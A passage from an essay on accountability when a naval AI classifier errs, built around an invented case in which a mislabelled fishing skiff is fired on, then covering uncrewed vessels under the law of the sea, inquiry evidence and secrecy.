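Elish's idea fits this case only in part. Sanchez was on the bridge and had real control over his crew's training and when to rearrange the controls, and the Navy also punished an admiral. But he pleaded guilty 15 months before the board published its findings on the screens. When a navy settles a captain's guilt before investigators have established what the equipment contributed, he may take more than his share of the blame. It would be fairer to finish the technical inquiry first, unless the captain is a danger to his ship or may destroy evidence.

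### A fishing boat and 12 seconds

Consider an invented case. A frigate is escorting a tanker through a strait at dusk. A week earlier, engineers ashore retrained its classifier to recognise explosive boats disguised as fishing skiffs. Without anyone knowing it, the new version also mislabels half of all genuine skiffs that carry stacked nets at dusk. The approved test contained three pictures of such skiffs, and the model labelled all three correctly. A model with this fault would do so one time in eight:

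0.5³ = 0.125

With ten such pictures, it would pass only about once in 1,000 attempts.

A skiff comes out from behind a merchant ship 600 metres away and heads for the frigate at 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. The crew must stop an explosive boat at least 200 metres from the ship, and the gun needs 14 seconds to aim and hit. That leaves the captain

(600 − 200) ÷ 15.4 − 14 = 12 seconds

The screen shows "attack craft, 0.94", and the watch officer reads the label aloud. The captain approves opening fire within the 12 seconds available, and three fishermen die.

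| | What they knew | What they controlled | What could have prevented the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pictures taken at dusk were scarce | The training data | Collecting more of them |
| Tester | The model had passed the approved test | How carefully to run the test, but not its size | Asking for a larger test |
| Update authority | The results, and how few pictures lay behind them | Whether and when ships could use the update | Limiting it to daylight |
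| Fleet commander | Crews in the strait might have only seconds | Routes, escorts and rules of engagement | Sending a helicopter to look ahead |
| Captain | The label, and the boat's speed and course | The ship's position and the order to fire | Keeping farther from the merchant ship, or holding fire |
| Watch officer | The label, and a brief camera view | What to tell the captain | Reporting the nets |

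On these facts, nobody clearly deserves severe blame. The captain had a fast boat heading for his ship, a label that agreed with what he saw, and no time for a warning shot. A court would struggle to convict him. His approval added little judgment, so an inquiry should mostly examine the hours before it. It should ask whether he had to pass so close to ships that could hide a boat, and whether he had told the watch to report what they saw as well as what the software displayed.

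The update authority has more to explain, because it accepted three pictures as enough to represent a common sight in the strait. Releasing the update early could have been reasonable if the need was urgent, for example if disguised boats had hit two tankers that week, but only with a warning that engineers had hardly tested it at dusk.

The state should compensate the fishermen's families whatever the answers. A state is responsible for its navy's conduct, but it might deny that it broke the law if the crew took every feasible precaution. It should still pay, because the navy, not the fishermen, chose to take the risk.

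Suppose the developer had noticed the fault and reported it, but the update authority had released the model without telling the ships. The authority would then bear most of the blame, because it knew of the danger and could have stopped it, and its officials might face prosecution. The captain is less to blame because he had no warning, not because others share the blame. Two people who both knew of the fault and could each have prevented the deaths could both be fully to blame.

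If the warning had reached the frigate and the captain had left the classifier on at dusk, he would bear much more of the blame. Having only 12 seconds would be a poor excuse, since he would have had days to switch it off. If he had asked to switch it off and the fleet commander had refused, the commander would bear the main responsibility.

The answer also changes if the tester left out the dusk pictures to meet a deadline and reported the test complete. He would then have deceived everyone who relied on his report. But a faulty model would have passed the three pictures one time in eight, so nobody can be certain that running the test would have saved the fishermen. That doubt could defeat a homicide charge, but not a charge of dereliction. If the update authority had openly waived the test, the tester would have done nothing wrong.

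### Ships without a master or crew

If an uncrewed vessel uses the same classifier, the captain and the watch officer may be ashore, or their jobs may not exist. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every state to ensure that a qualified master and officers are in charge of each of its ships, and that each crew is adequate in skills and number. Some lawyers argue that an adequate number can be zero and that a master can work ashore. Others reply that the drafters plainly assumed there would be people on board.

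The convention's definition of a warship causes more difficulty. A warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry their markings, and have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Under the US Navy's legal handbook, the officer and crew can fulfil these roles remotely. That reading is reasonable when an officer supervises one vessel over a working link, but strained when the vessel has been out of contact for days.

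Classification as a warship matters most in wartime, because traditionally only warships may attack enemy shipping or capture merchant vessels. It matters less for immunity, because on the high seas other states have no jurisdiction over any government ship on non-commercial service. If such a ship breaks a coastal state's rules on passage through the territorial sea and causes damage, the ship's own state is responsible. The law therefore usually makes a state responsible, even when it is unclear which person should answer for the decision.

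The collision regulations apply to warships too. They require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", which designers of uncrewed vessels hope to provide with cameras and microphones. They also do not excuse an owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglect, so a navy keeps its own duties even when a vessel has no master.

Navies should therefore name one commissioned officer as responsible for each uncrewed vessel at all times and record every handover. The officer also needs a realistic workload. If he is responsible for 12 vessels and each needs two decisions an hour, he has on average 2.5 minutes for each decision, and less when several requests arrive together. Naming an officer who cannot keep up would meet the formal requirement but create a moral crumple zone, in which he takes the blame for failures he had little power to prevent.

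### What an inquiry needs

The onboard log shows what the sensors, software and crew did, but much of the fishing-boat case happened ashore. Investigators would also need:

- a description of the training data, including known gaps;
- the test plan, the results and any tests that somebody shortened or waived;
- reports of faults, with the names of those who received them;
- the approval of the update, and any limits or objections;
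- orders, rules of engagement and requests for more time or equipment;
- the crew's training records, watch schedules and hours of sleep;
- reports of similar errors on other ships.

The navy should also keep a working copy of every version of the model. Investigators can then run the old and new versions on the recorded images. If both classify the skiff as an attack craft, the update did not introduce the error. Investigators can also show the unlabelled images to other watch officers and see how many recognise a fishing boat in the same few seconds.

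Filler warns against confusing traceability with accountability. Investigators can use a complete log to trace how the label reached the captain, but a person still has to explain why the navy trusted it. Witnesses may speak less freely if their words can end their careers. Navies can reduce this problem by separating the safety inquiry into causes from the disciplinary inquiry and limiting the use of safety interviews as evidence against the people interviewed. Prosecutors would still need access to the recordings and documents; otherwise, someone could use a safety inquiry to hide a crime.

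Suppliers may refuse to give investigators training data or test results, claiming they are trade secrets. A navy can prevent this by writing a right of access for investigators into the contract, which is much easier to do before an accident than after one.

### Secrecy and public accountability

A navy has good reason to keep some findings secret. If it disclosed that its classifier mistakes attackers for harmless boats when they carry stacked nets, an enemy could load its explosive boats with nets. Disclosing the opposite fault, that the classifier mistakes skiffs with stacked nets for attackers, would help fishermen stay safe. Secrecy can also protect an official who ignored a warning, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose it serves.

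The Navy redacted parts of the NTSB report on the *McCain*, but the public still learned about the screens, the training and the failed oversight. The redactions in the *Gettysburg* report, which hide names and penalties, are harder to defend. Pyle thinks the Navy should be wary of hiding such debates. In her view, the public hearings in the *Fitzgerald* case helped people discuss what they expect of commanders, even though the charges failed.

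A better arrangement would give full access to independent investigators and a legislative committee, all with security clearance. The public report could omit the exact weakness but state which offices made the important decisions, whether anyone had known of the fault, whether the navy had corrected it on other ships and what penalties followed. Some officers will object that even this much helps an enemy. That risk falls once the navy has replaced the model, so the investigators should set a date to review each redaction and require the navy to justify any that remain.

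Relatives should not have to wait for that date. Somebody with authority should tell them in person what happened and what the navy did wrong, and say plainly what must stay secret for now. If the dead were foreign fishermen, the navy should send someone who speaks the families' language, and pay compensation without making them promise silence.
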